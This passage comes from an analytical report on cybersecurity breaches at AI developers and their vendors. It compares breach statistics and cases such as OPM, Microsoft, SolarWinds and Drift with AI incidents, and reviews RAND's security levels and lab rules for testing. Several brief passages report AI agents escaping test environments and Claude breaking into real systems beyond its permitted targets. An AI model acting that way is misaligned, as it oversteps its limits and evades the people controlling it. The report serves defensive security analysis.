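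Mandiant's category covers only attacks in which someone breaks into one organisation and uses that access to reach others. Mandiant lists software supply-chain attacks separately. The category may also miss some vendor breaches because Mandiant investigates on behalf of the organisation that hires it. After a theft like the one from Northgate's help-desk vendor, the vendor would probably hire the investigators, who might then record the cause as phishing.

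A developer deciding which vendors to trust with its data needs a figure somewhere between 5% and 48%. Neither extreme answers its question.

Verizon also has unusually direct evidence of how vendors manage their cloud accounts, from a company that checks those accounts from the inside. Only 23% of the vendors with missing or badly configured multi-factor authentication had fixed every instance, although they fixed half of all instances within about a month. Fixing half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months. The eight-month figure comes from a much smaller sample, but the slower pace makes sense. Few people dispute that an administrator should have a second proof of identity, whereas somebody has to study the work an account is used for before deciding that its permissions are excessive.

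### How large is the "human element"?

Verizon's 62% covers breaches to which people contributed unintentionally, though news reports often turn it into a claim that people cause most breaches. DomainTools reproduces the 2025 edition's breakdown of this category: credential abuse featured in 32% of breaches, social attacks such as phishing in 23%, errors in 14%, and people running malicious software in 7%. These add up to 76%, but the total for the human element was 60%, because some breaches fall into more than one group. If an employee types a password into a fake page and the thief uses it, the breach appears under both social attacks and credential abuse.

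The total also depends heavily on what the category includes. Consider 100 invented breaches:

- In 14, a member of staff made an error, such as leaving a folder open.
- In 20, an attacker tricked someone, and in 12 of those the attacker then used that person's password.
- In another 20, the intruder logged in with a stolen password, and nobody knows where it came from.
- In 30, the intruder exploited a known flaw that the company hadn't repaired.
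- In the last 16, the intruder used a flaw for which no repair existed.

| What counts as human | Share of breaches |
|---|---|
| Staff errors | 14% |
| Errors and people who were tricked | 34% |
| Those, plus stolen passwords of unknown origin | 54% |
| Those, plus known flaws left unrepaired | 84% |

People's behaviour is the same in every row. Stolen credentials appear in 32 of these breaches, social attacks in 20 and errors in 14. These add up to 66 rather than 54, the number of separate breaches, because some breaches involve more than one of the three.

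Verizon's definition is closest to the third row, and both of its boundaries are debatable. It counts the use of a stolen password as human, although the thief may have taken the password from another company's database, in which case the owner's only mistake was reusing it. Verizon doesn't count leaving a known flaw open as human on its own, although that usually results from someone's decision about what to repair first. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary by the head of Mandiant's consulting business, attributes the "vast majority of successful intrusions" to human and systemic failures, a description so broad that it is hard to think of an intrusion it would exclude.

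The main categories overlap too. Verizon's shares of breaches involving the human element, third parties and exploited flaws add up to 141%. The Mixpanel breach began with deceptive text messages and exposed OpenAI's data at a vendor, so it would count as both a human-element and a third-party breach. Adding the shares, or splitting a security budget in proportion to them, counts such breaches twice.

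### A share of breaches is not a risk

In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns that a 48% share for ransomware doesn't give a company a 48% chance of an attack. The percentage describes only organisations that suffered a breach, noticed it, and had it reach one of Verizon's contributors. The risk from a particular route is

chance of any breach × share of breaches that use that route

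A share can therefore fall while the risk rises. Stolen credentials started 22% of breaches in one edition and 13% in the next, but the total number of breaches nearly doubled. Applying those shares to all of them gives roughly 2,700 cases in the first edition and 2,900 in the second. This increase doesn't prove that the risk rose, because Verizon found new contributors and collected more cases in bulk from large criminal campaigns.

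Measuring risk requires asking companies that had no breach as well. The British government does this in its *Cyber Security Breaches Survey*. In the 2025 edition, 43% of all businesses and 74% of large ones said they had experienced a breach or attack in the previous year. Most of these were phishing attempts, many of which presumably failed, and only about 1% of businesses had suffered a ransomware crime. The 2% yearly risk assumed earlier for each of a developer's 40 partners is therefore plausible for a serious breach at an ordinary company. It is probably too low for vendors that hold AI developers' data or keys, since criminals have more reason to target them.

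All these counts leave out undetected breaches, which especially affects the figures for skilled intruders. Mandiant found that attackers went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, but for espionage groups the median was 122. Intruders using one espionage tool, BRICKSTORM, stayed for nearly 400 days. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intruder, the record of how it got in is gone. Mandiant's percentages cover only cases with a known way in, so they may miss the routes that the best intruders prefer, even when those intruders are eventually caught.

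Ransomware is easier to notice than covert theft because the attackers demand payment. Verizon acknowledges that ransomware may be overrepresented in its data because so many cases are available, partly from lists that the gangs publish. The gangs may also have invented some of the entries. An AI developer worried about a foreign government secretly copying its training methods should give the overall averages less weight than a hospital would.

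Each breach also counts once regardless of the loss, so a misdirected email containing one customer's address has the same weight as the theft of a model.

### Secrets that AI companies expose

Neither Verizon nor Mandiant gives separate figures for AI developers. Two other companies have counted the credentials that people leave in public code. Both sell tools for finding them, so large totals help their business.

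Wiz's *Exposure Report*, published in November 2025, examined the private companies on the Forbes AI 50, a yearly list of prominent AI firms that includes Anthropic. It found that 65% had leaked verified secrets on GitHub. Wiz excluded a few companies with no GitHub presence and didn't say how many remained, but the 65% probably represents about 30 companies.

Wiz searched much more thoroughly than an ordinary scanner, looking through old versions of code, deleted copies and the personal accounts of people connected with each company. A single secret was enough to put a company on the list, but some finds were serious. One token opened about 1,000 private models, and several employees' keys at the same company exposed training data. When Wiz tried to warn the companies, almost half its messages got no reply or never reached anyone. The same problem kept xAI's first leaked key working for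 two months.

The 65% sounds alarming, but Wiz didn't run the same search on companies outside AI. A rough comparison is possible using GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), which found secrets in 5.6% of the public repositories (project folders) that it monitored. If a company has 20 public repositories, and each independently has that chance of containing a secret, the chance that at least one does is

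1 − 0.944²⁰ ≈ 68%

The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, because not all the secrets GitGuardian found are verified and Wiz also searched beyond companies' own repositories. Still, an AI company could end up on Wiz's list without being unusually careless. Leaks aren't inevitable, though, since Wiz found none at one company with 60 public repositories.

GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, up 34% from the year before, which it describes as the biggest yearly increase it has recorded. But the number of saved code changes grew by 43%, so the number of secrets per change fell by about 6%. The increase therefore reflects more programming rather than more carelessness.

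Keys to AI services are an exception. GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked keys, 81% more than the year before, including 113,000 for DeepSeek. Part of the increase comes from the many new detectors the company added for AI services. Most of these keys presumably belong to customers. A thief could use them to run models at the customer's expense, as happened to METR, but not to open DeepSeek's research files. So counts of leaked AI keys are weak evidence about how well AI developers protect their models.

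GitGuardian found that people connected with 13 consulting firms had published 1,834 highly sensitive secrets, potentially affecting 1,203 client companies. Five firms accounted for 72% of the incidents, which may reflect poor habits or just a larger number of programmers. GitGuardian also found secrets in 32% of internal repositories, a much higher rate than in public ones, so an intruder who reaches a vendor's private code has a good chance of finding credentials for other systems.

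Many of those keys will keep working. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested secrets that had been valid in 2022, and 64% still were. GitGuardian says keys stay valid because replacing one can break whatever depends on it, and nobody may know everywhere it is used.

### Is AI shifting the balance towards software flaws?

The 2026 edition of Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) was the first in which exploited flaws overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in. The report's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), links the change to AI, which it says has cut the time attackers need from months to hours. If this is right, a developer that concentrates on passwords and keys may be underprepared for the most common kind of attack.

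Slow repairs increase the danger. The US agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to use. Organisations fully repaired 26% of the listed flaws found in their systems in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. In Verizon's data, 60% to 70% of instances of these flaws are still open a week after detection, and 35% after four weeks. An attacker who can build a working attack in one week instead of four therefore finds nearly twice as many targets open.

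Installing fixes promptly can't stop attacks that begin before a fix exists. Kutscher estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting flaws on average seven days before the software's maker released a fix, though a few flaws that spies used secretly for months could account for much of that average.

The evidence that AI caused the change in 2025 is much weaker. Exploited flaws have topped Mandiant's list for six years, since well before models could find them, and their share was about a third in both 2024 and 2025. Kutscher doesn't consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Verizon collected data in bulk from large campaigns, several of which relied on a single flaw, and this may also have raised the share it reported. Of the listed flaws that attackers exploited almost daily, 80% dated from before 2024, so nobody needed AI to discover them.

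Verizon also studied 793 malicious users whom Anthropic had caught misusing its models. Of the techniques they asked about for getting into systems, 32% involved exploiting flaws and 44% involved phishing. Yet phishing's share of breaches stayed at 16%, so the number of attackers who ask AI for help with a technique is a poor guide to how often it succeeds. Less than 2.5% of all the techniques these users asked about were rare.

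None of these figures show what happened in 2026, because Verizon's cases end in October 2025 and Mandiant's in December. Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* notes that Verizon collected its data before the release of Claude Mythos. Models have improved greatly since then. Hacktron's researchers used one to build an attack overnight, and OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment through a previously unknown flaw.

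Both of those were tests, however. The criminal attacks on AI companies and their vendors described earlier mostly relied on stolen or exposed credentials, and none is known to have begun with AI finding a new flaw in a widely used product. Companies such as Fireworks and Braintrust haven't fully explained how their intruders got in, so some of the attacks could still have begun that way. The attackers who targeted METR in May used AI agents to search for flaws, but they also tried stolen passwords and phishing.

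AI is also giving attackers more credentials to steal. Every AI service a company connects needs a key, and AI coding tools produce more code in which someone can leave one. GitGuardian reported that code changes made with Claude Code in 2025 contained secrets about twice as often as the average, although the gap had closed by December.

Attackers often exploit a flaw and use a stolen credential in the same attack. In Hacktron's test of OpenAI, for example, Verizon would record the forum's flaw as the way in, but Hacktron also needed employees' accounts to reach internal code. Even if AI makes flaws the usual first step, least privilege and short-lived credentials will still determine how far many intruders get.

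The next edition of Verizon's report should cover most of 2026 and will be a better test of AI's effect. The overall share of breaches involving exploited flaws could rise again because one large campaign hit thousands of companies. A rise in attacks that use newly discovered flaws, measured among the same contributors as before, would be much stronger evidence that AI is responsible.

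## Comparable breaches in other high-security software

Breach counts like Verizon's show how often each route appears, but not how one failure led to the next. Official inquiries or the companies involved have described that sequence of failures in some detail for six large breaches outside AI. The six include breaches through a stolen contractor login, a software update containing malicious code, and a vendor that held its customers' tokens, so they can be compared fairly directly with the AI cases.

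### Passwords with no second proof

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps files on federal employees, including the background investigations for their security clearances, which can cover debts, drug use and foreign contacts. In March 2014 a third party alerted OPM to an intruder in its systems, and OPM watched the intruder for two months. On 7 May, during that period, a second intruder logged in with the OPM credentials of a contractor who worked on background investigations. OPM expelled the first intruder on 27 May, but its clean-up missed the second intrusion.

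According to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016), the second intruder copied the background investigations in July and August, personnel records in December and fingerprints the following March. OPM discovered the breach in April 2015, after a contractor on its security team pointed out traffic to a website whose name resembled OPM's. By then the intruder had personnel records of 4.2 million people and investigation data on 21.5 million, according to *Information Security*, a follow-up by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The intruder also had the fingerprints of 5.6 million people, according to Biometric Update's *House oversight committee OPM breach report calls for zero trust model*.

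The intruder needed only a password, as did 99% of the people who used OPM's networks, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016). Federal rules had long required a second form of authentication. The congressional committee concluded that requiring it for remote logins "would have precluded continued access by the intruder", as quoted by Krebs on Security (2016). OPM's inspector general had been warning the agency for years, so earlier records support this conclusion, though Dekker would distrust it because it was reached after the event.

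The contractor worked for KeyPoint, a background-investigation vendor. In *OPM Data Breach*, KeyPoint's chief executive, Hess (2015), told Congress that the company was not responsible because the employee had been working on OPM's systems, not KeyPoint's. Democrats on the committee put more of the blame on contractors, while the Republican majority blamed OPM's leaders. CyberScoop reported that KeyPoint had stored OPM credentials improperly. Regardless of who lost the password, only OPM could have required more than a password to log in to its systems.

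Hess also stressed that KeyPoint had always held the security approvals its federal contracts required. In August 2014 a government team tested KeyPoint's network and found no malware. A month later another government team found sophisticated malware on two KeyPoint computers. Hess said neither that team nor KeyPoint found evidence that sensitive personal data had left the network. Still, a customer relying on the approvals and the August test would have believed the network was clean.

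Ten years after the OPM intrusion, criminals attacked customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses other companies' data, in a similar way. They collected data from about 165 organisations, according to *Snowflake Users Targeted for Data Theft and Extortion* (Pernet, 2024). Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree* names the bank Santander and the ticket seller Ticketmaster among them. Cloud Security Alliance's *Unpacking the 2024 Snowflake Data Breach* estimates that the thieves made more than $2 million from extortion.

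SecurityWeek reported that Mandiant traced every case it handled to a customer's own credentials and found no sign of a break-in at Snowflake itself. Infostealers, malicious programs that collect saved passwords, had taken some of the credentials as early as 2020. Some came from computers that contractors also used privately. The attacks required an infected computer, a password that had not been changed since it was stolen, and an account without multi-factor authentication, and customers controlled the last two.

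Snowflake also had some control over these weaknesses. In July 2024 it gave its customers' administrators a way to require multi-factor authentication for all their users, and in October it made this the default for users in new accounts. Snowflake could see which accounts lacked multi-factor authentication long before the thefts, but the data at risk belonged to its customers. This is Anderson's problem again, although here the customers had also neglected a precaution of their own.

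### Companies that check other companies' logins

Okta runs login checks for thousands of organisations, including OpenAI. To diagnose a customer's problem, Okta's support staff may ask for a recording of the browser's traffic, which can contain live session tokens. Between 28 September and 17 October 2023, an intruder opened support files belonging to 134 customers and used tokens from the files to take over sessions at five of those customers.

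The intruder got in with a service account, which is an account for a program rather than a person. Okta's chief security officer, Bradbury (2023), explains in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* that an employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in the browser of a work laptop, and that the service account's password had been saved in that profile. Okta thinks the intruder most likely broke into that Google account or one of the employee's own devices, neither of which Okta could monitor.

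The password manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity to Okta one day after the intrusion began. Okta's security team assumed that 1Password had a malware or phishing problem. The security company BeyondTrust made a similar report on 2 October. Okta searched its logs for two weeks without finding the downloads, because the intruder had opened the files through a different tab from the one staff normally used, which the system recorded as a different kind of event. BeyondTrust then supplied an IP address the intruder had used, and Okta found the account three days later.

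Okta's first figure for affected customers, under 1%, was also incomplete. In November its staff re-ran the reports that the intruder had downloaded and noticed that one original file was larger than their copy. Bradbury reported later that month in *October Customer Support Security Incident* that the original held the names and email addresses of everyone who used the support system, including contacts at nearly all customers. About 6% of Okta's customers, or more than 1,000, still had administrators without multi-factor authentication, according to Krebs on Security (2023). Those administrators were on the stolen list, so attackers could target them with deceptive messages, as they could the API users in Mixpanel's records.

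Microsoft's breach the same year centred on a more powerful credential, a secret key used to sign login tokens. When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, the login system issues a signed token, and the email service checks the signature. Anyone who has the key can therefore write a valid token for any user it covers, without that user's password or second proof of identity.

In May and June 2023 a group tied to the Chinese government used one such key to read the email of 22 organisations and 503 individuals. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and the State Department alone lost about 60,000 messages. The best account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel that the US government set up to study major incidents. It describes several failures that the intruders needed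 together:

- Microsoft created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. But staff replaced these keys by hand, and after a replacement caused a major outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing them.
- No system warned anyone that an old key was still active.
- The key was supposed to work only for consumer accounts. When Microsoft began publishing its consumer and business keys in one list, it didn't properly update the software that checked them, so the consumer key opened business email too.

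Northgate's missing expiry date and the first failure have the same cause. Replacing a credential had caused visible trouble, while keeping it caused none until someone stole it.

When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still didn't know how the group got the key. Microsoft had examined 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole it and that the group used a quantum computer. It suspected a link to a 2021 intrusion but had no specific evidence of one. In that intrusion, the same group got in through the infected device of an engineer whose company Microsoft had just bought. In September 2023 Microsoft publicly named a crash file as the probable source of the key. It soon realised that it hadn't found a crash file containing the key, but it didn't correct the statement until March 2024.

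The Board concluded that Microsoft's "security culture was inadequate". It also interviewed all the large American cloud providers and found that others had controls Microsoft lacked, so its conclusion was based on more than hindsight. Google, for example, records many of the tokens it issues, so a forged one doesn't match the record. Google had rebuilt its system after a Chinese group broke into it in 2009. The comparison shows that the missing controls were practical at Microsoft's scale, though it doesn't prove that Google would have stopped this attack.

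### Software that reaches thousands of customers

SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to monitor their networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service had access to SolarWinds' systems from as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022). The intruders did a test run that October and then put malicious code into the updates SolarWinds released between March and June 2020. They inserted it while the automatic build system was assembling the program, so the stored source code stayed clean, as it did at LiteLLM six years later. The finished updates carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature, so customers who checked it could not detect the tampering that way.

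Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the poisoned versions, but the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them, according to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*. The company has an interest in reporting a low number, though it says government estimates agree. Some customers never installed the update. Others were protected without knowing about the attack because they had installed the update on servers without internet access, where the malicious code could not contact its operators.

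The security company FireEye found an intrusion in its own systems in November 2020 and told SolarWinds that Orion had been compromised, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*. SolarWinds never established how the intruders first got in, but it narrowed the possibilities to an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing or a deception such as phishing. Orion was one of several routes into victims' networks in the wider campaign, according to the Atlantic Council's *Broken Trust Report Summary* (2021). FireEye noted that once inside, the group preferred legitimate credentials to malware.

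In 2025 another group reached far more organisations without altering any software. The sales software maker Salesloft owns Drift, a chat agent for company websites. Customers connected Drift to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. The connection used an OAuth token, which lets one application act in another without a password.

Intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and used it to copy code and add a guest user, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. They also entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took customers' tokens, according to Security Affairs' *Hackers breached Salesloft's GitHub in March*. From 8 to 18 August they used the tokens to export data from Salesforce accounts. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift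 AI* (2025).

Google and Cloudflare were both victims. Cloudflare's hardware keys had stopped thieves with valid passwords in 2022, but they didn't help this time because the stolen token was held by Drift, a program that doesn't log in with a hardware key.

Okta also used Drift, and the intruders tried Okta's token. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* reports that the attempts failed because the company's Salesforce account accepted connections only from approved IP addresses. CyberScoop explains that few companies set such limits because every vendor has to supply its addresses and staff have to enter them by hand.

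### How well the AI cases match

| Breach | Check that the intruder passed or avoided | Closest AI case | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPM | Password | The contractor's access to Claude Mythos Preview | OPM's intruder used a stolen login; the Mythos contractor had a genuine one |
| Snowflake customers | Password | xAI's keys, which kept working after exposure | Malware took the passwords; people published xAI's keys by accident |
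| Okta | Login, by copying session tokens | METR's key, stolen from a researcher's personal server | Okta's breach exposed its customers; METR lost mainly credits |
| Microsoft | Signature on login tokens | The Claude Code leak, in which a manual step went wrong | Spies exploited Microsoft's errors; Anthropic published its code itself |
| SolarWinds | Signature on updates | LiteLLM and Mercor | Spies picked a few targets; LiteLLM's malware stole from every machine it could |
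| Salesloft Drift | Login, by using stored tokens | Fireworks AI and its customers | More than 700 possible victims, against three known customers |

The last two matches are the closest, because in each pair the attackers used the same technique to reach many customers through one vendor. The Microsoft and Claude Code cases are alike more in management than in technique. Both companies relied on people to repeat a manual task correctly, though both had been given good reason to automate it.

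None of the six cases closely resembles the test environments that Irregular ran for several AI developers. Microsoft's key list is the closest, because two parts of the company's systems treated different keys as valid, much as Anthropic and Irregular had different assumptions about internet access. But a hostile group had to find Microsoft's mistake from outside, while Anthropic's model was already inside the environment and had instructions to hack something.

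The match also depends on how the cases were chosen. Governments hold inquiries into breaches that went badly, so these six can't show how often a stolen contractor login or a poisoned update leads to disaster. They are better evidence that inexperience can't be the whole explanation for similar failures at AI startups. OPM was an old government agency and Microsoft one of the world's richest software companies, and both left a credential usable in ways their own rules or plans forbade.

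### Slow discovery, often by someone else

| Breach | Time before discovery | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | About 22 months | FireEye |
| OPM | About 11 months | A contractor on OPM's security team |
| Salesloft Drift | At least five months from the first entry | Unclear from public accounts |
| Microsoft | About a month | The State Department |
| Okta | 18 days until Okta found the account | 1Password, after one day |
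| Snowflake customers | At most 16 days for the first known victim | Outsiders who came across stolen records |

The Snowflake entry relies on Candid.Technology's *UNC5537 targets Snowflake customer databases*, which dates the discovery to the same month as the first attacks. The one month listed for Microsoft covers only the time the attackers there spent reading email. If they took the key in 2021, as Microsoft suspects, the theft went unnoticed for about two years.

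Several of the AI breaches were also discovered late or by outsiders. A thief had METR's key for three weeks, a reporter revealed the access to Mythos, and a crashed computer at FutureSearch exposed the poisoned LiteLLM. But some companies, such as Mixpanel and Hugging Face, noticed their own intruders. Breaches that a company catches early probably attract less attention, so lists of famous cases overstate the role of outsiders.

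But customers had an advantage over the vendors in detecting the Okta and Microsoft breaches. 1Password knew what its own administrators normally did, and the State Department knew how its staff normally opened email. The State Department had written its own alarm, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", and investigated when it went off, even though it had sometimes given false alarms. Okta and Microsoft were monitoring thousands of customers whose habits they knew much less well.

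An AI developer can't count on customers to notice if someone steals its weights or training methods. Copying a research file from a data-labelling firm leaves no sign in customers' accounts, so only the developer and the firm are in a position to detect it. In the Okta and Microsoft breaches, the companies in that position were the last to understand what was happening.

### Losses that nobody can cancel

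On 24 June 2023 Microsoft cancelled the stolen key. The intruders almost immediately began sending phishing messages to the people whose email they had been reading, which is good evidence that they had lost their access. An AI lab can cancel a stolen login to a model in the same way, but it can't cancel a stolen copy of the model's weights.

Several of the older breaches also involved permanent losses, so AI is not sharply different in this respect. Cancelling Microsoft's key didn't bring back the State Department's 60,000 emails, and OPM can't issue 5.6 million people with new fingerprints. Losing fingerprints is worse than losing model weights in that fingerprints stay accurate for life, whereas a stolen model loses much of its value once anyone can download a better one. Until then, though, the stolen weights do more harm in one respect, because a thief can put a working model to new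 uses every day.

The more practical difference is how much a late discovery still saves. The intruder in Microsoft's email service gained a little more with each day of access, so finding the breach after a month instead of a year prevented most of the possible loss. With weights, nearly all the loss comes when the copy is complete. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes and the thief can send out 100 megabytes a second. The copy then takes

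2,000,000 ÷ 100 = 20,000 seconds

or about five and a half hours. None of the discovery times in the table would have been any use. If the developer's network allowed only one megabyte a second to leave, the same copy would take 23 days. Okta's 18 days would then have been just quick enough, and Microsoft's month would not. Limits on outgoing data therefore help even a developer that is bad at noticing intruders, although they do nothing for a training method that fits in an email.

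Access to a model gives an intruder an ability as well as whatever information the model contains. An intruder with OPM's files could learn about federal employees, but one with a model like Mythos could look for flaws in software made by companies that have never dealt with Anthropic. A 2011 theft from the security company RSA, which the Board links to the group behind the Microsoft breach, is a partial precedent. RSA lost the secret keys behind login devices that tens of millions of people used. The theft gave the intruders an ability too, but only against RSA's customers, and RSA could replace the devices.

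Growth and openness are harder to assess. AI developers hire quickly, and their researchers benefit from reading each other's code and results, so a single login may give access to much of that work. Amazon and Oracle can give each cloud customer separate keys because customers don't need to see each other's data. Dividing up a research group the same way would slow its work, and none of the six inquiries had to consider that tradeoff. The evidence on growth is mixed. Microsoft's engineer arrived with an infected device because Microsoft had bought a firm and connected its staff before properly checking their machines, and the Board warned that attackers may target a firm once its purchase has been announced. But the key-management system that failed at Microsoft was more than 20 years old. A young company has fewer forgotten systems, though one that releases software daily will soon accumulate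 them.

### Which reforms have evidence behind them

Okta's limit on internet addresses blocked intruders who tried to use a working token, and stopping a real attack is the best evidence for any safeguard. Okta sells login security and reported the success itself, but it matched the attempts to details that Google had published about the attackers, and other Drift customers without the limit lost data. The limit wouldn't stop an intruder who sent requests from the vendor's own servers. It's also unclear whether Okta introduced the limit because of its 2023 breach.

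There is good evidence that agencies adopted multi-factor authentication more widely after the OPM breach, and indirect evidence that it worked. After the breach, the White House gave agencies 30 days to tighten their defences. The White House's *Strengthening & Enhancing Federal Cybersecurity for the 21st Century* reports that the share of civilian agencies' users with strong authentication, usually a smart card, rose from 42% to 72%. For users with special privileges, it rose from 33% to nearly 75%. By November 2015 the overall figure was 81%, according to the *Annual Report* of OMB, the White House budget office. Agencies had ignored the requirement for years but made this change in well under a year, so the earlier delay can't have been mainly technical.

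These figures measure how many people had the protection, not how many break-ins it prevented. That limitation matters less here than for most reforms, because the studies of account takeovers described earlier found very large effects. A quarter of the privileged users, whose accounts were the most useful to a thief, still lacked the protection when the 30 days ended.

OPM's other repairs are the best documented of all because GAO's auditors did not close a recommendation on OPM's word alone. GAO's *Information Security* (2017) reports that OPM had completed 11 of 19 recommendations from the government's emergency response team by August 2017. By September 2018 it had carried out 51 of GAO's own 80. OPM rejected one outright, a recommendation to put a security tool on contractors' workstations. The theft had begun with a contractor's login, but OPM said other controls did the same job and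 provided no evidence of them.

Providing logs for free is a sensible reform that would plausibly help customers detect intrusions. The State Department detected the intruders through a log of mailbox access that Microsoft then sold only as part of a premium service. The Board recommended that cloud companies provide such logs free and keep them for at least six months, and noted that Microsoft had recently stopped charging for its own. But the State Department also had staff who wrote an alert and followed it up, and nobody seems to have published how many customers now read the free logs.

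Several company reforms are well designed but have not been tested publicly. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, with separate credentials, and compares the results. An intruder would have to make the same change in all three, which should be much harder than corrupting one, though less so for a group with nine months to study the company before its first trial. Okta blocked personal Google profiles on work laptops, which closes the route this thief probably used. It also added an option that makes administrators log in again when their network changes, but customers had to turn it on.

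Just after the report came out, Robert Joyce, a member of the Board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he saw "significant effort" at Microsoft to improve basic security. The results are harder to judge. Microsoft had announced its security programme in November 2023, and two months later it disclosed that Russian intelligence had been reading its executives' email. This was too soon to show that the programme had failed, but there is little evidence that it worked. The Board wanted CISA to check the large cloud companies every year and publish what it found. CRN's *Microsoft Slammed By U.S. Board Over Cloud Email Breach* points out that the Board had no power to enforce this. The government dismissed all the Board's members in January 2025, and CISA doesn't appear to have published any such check.

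The US government has since reversed one of the main reforms that followed the SolarWinds breach. In 2020, none of 23 federal agencies had fully adopted the recommended practices for managing supply-chain risk, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2021). The government later barred agencies from using certain software unless its producer declared on a standard form that it followed secure development practices, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). In January 2026, the budget office's director, Vought, withdrew the rule as "unproven and burdensome" and told each agency to set requirements that fit its own risks (*Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, 2026).

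It is fair to call the form "unproven". Producers filled it in about themselves, a weakness it shares with the questionnaire that Northgate sends its vendors, and no published study shows that it prevented a breach. But the memo gives no evidence that the form prevented none, or that 20-odd agencies writing their own rules will do better. Agencies had plenty of discretion in 2020, when GAO found that none of them had finished the job, which is a reason to doubt that they will do better now.

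After the Drift thefts, Google Threat Intelligence Group advised affected organisations to review every application connected to Drift and replace those applications' credentials. About two months later, starting in late October 2025, attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another application that companies connect to Salesforce, and used them in the same way, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*. Replacing Drift's tokens could not have prevented this, because Gainsight held separate tokens. Only customers who had limited where any vendor's token could be used would have been safe, and nobody has reported how many had.

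## What labs and standards now require of vendors and access

Advice on closing these routes is older than most of the incidents. In 2024 RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including through exposed credentials, incorrect configuration and vendors with access to information. Its real-world examples included the OPM breach and Microsoft's overly broad sharing link. Developers and governments have since written rules. How much those rules help depends partly on whom they cover, because a rule that applies only to a developer's own computers doesn't protect a help-desk vendor's computers.

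### RAND's five security levels

RAND asked 32 experts, mostly from government, security companies and AI developers, which attackers could use which methods. It then drew up five security levels. Each level lists measures that should stop attackers with a given amount of money, time and skill, and includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of its measures on vendors and access |
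|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person, several days, $1,000 | Least privilege; multi-factor authentication |
| 2 | One skilled professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Hardware keys for sensitive actions; a security review of every new vendor |
| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider | Vendors as secure as the developer; two people to approve changes to sensitive code |
| 4 | 100 experts, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data; constant tests of isolation |
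| 5 | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for those serving customers |

Level 2 isn't designed to stop insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Level 3 limits how many people can access the weights. Up to 100 may run their own code on them with capped output, 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. RAND also wants staff to report worrying behaviour. It cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed something before the arrest. Colleagues are much less likely to notice anything about a contractor who works from home for a vendor.

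At level 3, RAND requires any supplier whose employees, code or services could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the developer. If OpenAI had applied this to Mixpanel, it would have had to insist on much better security there or send less data. But the developer still has to find out how secure the vendor is. At level 3, RAND also rules out giving any outside service access to the weights, and it suspected that standard cloud services couldn't meet level 4.

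None of this is binding, and RAND described its lists as a guide for security teams, not a standard. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought level 3 would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously slow the most capable governments.

Knowing the catalogue doesn't guarantee good practice either. Dan Lahav, one of its co-authors, is chief executive of Irregular, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Irregular ran the test environments from which several developers' models reached the internet. However, RAND wrote its levels to protect weights, and those environments presumably held none.

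In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the five levels to training methods. Their main principle is compartmentalisation, dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it. They added former employees to the list of risks, since people still remember the methods after their accounts are closed. They also warn that an internal AI assistant with access to all of a developer's code could reveal parts of it to someone who isn't allowed to see them. The first two levels are ordinary good practice. The top two could include restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, which would change how a company works far more than securing its servers would.

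### What developers have changed

After Claude broke into real systems from Irregular's environment, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. It then asked every organisation that tests such models with weakened misuse filters to commit to a set of rules:

- The environment has no internet access by default and connects only to the model's API. The tester verifies this before every evaluation.
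- The API key stays outside the environment.
- The tester checks that the task can be solved, because a model with an impossible task tends to look for other ways to finish it.
- The prompt lists the permitted targets and gives limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims that may turn out to be false.
- A monitor that knows those limits watches each run, alerts a person and ends the run if the model crosses them.

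These rules apply in full to outside partners that run hacking tests with their own software. They don't apply to customers whose models have the usual filters, or to data-labelling firms, analytics companies or makers of publishing tools. In August, Anthropic was still writing companion rules for partners with access to Mythos 5.

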